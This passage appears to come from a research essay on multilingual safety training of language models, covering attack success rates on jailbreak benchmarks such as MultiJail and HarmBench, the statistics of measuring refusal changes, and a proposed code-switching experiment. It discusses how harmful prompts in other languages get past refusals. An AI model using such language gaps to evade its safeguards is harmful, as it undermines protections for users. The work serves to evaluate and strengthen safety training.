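Neuwinger and colleagues also trained a base version of Apertus, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse. After the same training, the average attack success rate outside English was 1.5% for the base version and 1.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Even if all the base version's unsafe answers had been in held-out languages, the average across those languages would have been only about 5.5%. Earlier safety training therefore seems unnecessary for most of the transfer, although the pretraining text could have included some refusals.

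### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that training lowers the share of unsafe answers from 30% to 20%. (These figures are invented.) If each rate comes from *n* prompts, the standard error of the fall is

√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 315 prompts per run, the size of MultiJail in one language, the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. With 20 prompts in one category of harm, it is 10 points plus or minus 27, so the true change could be anything from a large improvement to a large deterioration.

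About 140 prompts in the category would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. Krasnodębska and colleagues have 100 prompts per category in each language, which would give a margin of 12 points. Most of MultiJail's 18 categories have far too few prompts.

Comparing trained and held-out harms takes even more data, because it means comparing two changes. Suppose the rate of unsafe answers fell by 10 percentage points for trained harms and by 5 for held-out ones, with 315 prompts in each group. The margin of error on the 5-point difference would be almost 10 points, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the training had carried over to the held-out harms fully or only in part.

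These calculations treat the two runs as independent, but researchers usually give the same prompts to a model before and after training. A paired test suits this better because it considers only the prompts on which the result changed. Kabir and colleagues used one called McNemar's test to compare forms of Bangla. Its statistic is

(|improved − worsened| − 1)² / (improved + worsened)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

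Suppose that unsafe answers fall from 95 to 63 out of 315. If 40 prompts improved and 8 got worse, McNemar's statistic (with continuity correction) is 20.0, and pairing narrows the 95% interval for the fall to about 6 to 14 points. If the same fall came from 70 prompts improving and 38 getting worse, the statistic is only 8.9 and the interval is about 4 to 17 points. Pairing therefore helps most when few prompts get worse. It can't make up for having only 20 prompts in a category. If unsafe answers there fell from six to four because two prompts improved and none got worse, the statistic would be 0.5.

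Variants of the same prompt aren't independent evidence either. The HarmBench part of the test by Neuwinger and colleagues has 216,486 prompts, all derived from 200 English ones. A model that is weak on one of those requests will probably fail on many of its variants, so the calculation should treat all variants of a request as one unit. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and researchers can measure that variation only by repeating the training.

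### An experiment to isolate code-switching

A fair test would train two models on the same requests in nearly the same words, varying only whether the languages are mixed. Researchers could start with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, each in English and Korean. One model would train on the separate English and Korean versions. The other would train on versions with matching phrases swapped between the two languages. "I need a new passport" and "새 여권이 필요해요" would become "I need a new 여권" and "새 passport가 필요해요". Apart from a small change to a Korean ending, the mixed pair has the same words as the original pair. Rooryck and colleagues used a similar control in pretraining.

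Both models would learn from the same responses, half in Korean and half in English. Otherwise, one might refuse more often just because it had seen more Korean refusals. The experiment would also need other comparisons.

| Model | Training examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Gives the starting rates |
| English only | 4,000 in English, including paraphrases | Shows what English training achieves alone |
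| Separate languages | 2,000 in Korean and 2,000 in English | Shows what ordinary translation adds |
| Mixed languages | 4,000 with swapped phrases | Shows what mixing adds |
| Harmless mixtures | 4,000 with swapped phrases, all harmless | Shows whether mixed text changes refusal without any refusal examples |

The last model is needed because Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning alone can raise or lower refusal. All four models should also be trained on the same total amount of text, because Korean and English versions of a request can differ in length.

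The order of the examples can be random. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the curriculum text for their smaller model, it scored only 0.6 points lower on Korean exam questions than with the planned order.

To hold out some harms, the researchers could divide the harm categories into two groups, remove prompts that belong to both, and train on one group. They would then swap the groups and repeat the experiment, in case one group was easier. The test languages should include Korean, Javanese and Swahili, along with Korean-English mixtures. In a second version, they could train on Javanese and English and hold out Korean. Ideally, the starting model's training data would be public, so that they could check which languages and harms the data already covered.

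Native speakers should write the test prompts from scratch, with at least 300 harmful prompts for each of the four conditions in each language, along with harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Other native speakers would label the answers without knowing which model produced them. Each model would need several training runs.

The comparison between the mixed-language and separate-language models matters most. If the mixed-language model did better only on Korean-English prompts, code-switched training would be useful for people who write that way, but not as a general remedy. If it also refused more Javanese prompts about held-out harms, without refusing more harmless ones, the mixing itself would have improved refusal in a new language and on a new harm. If the two models did equally well, developers could train on ordinary translations instead.
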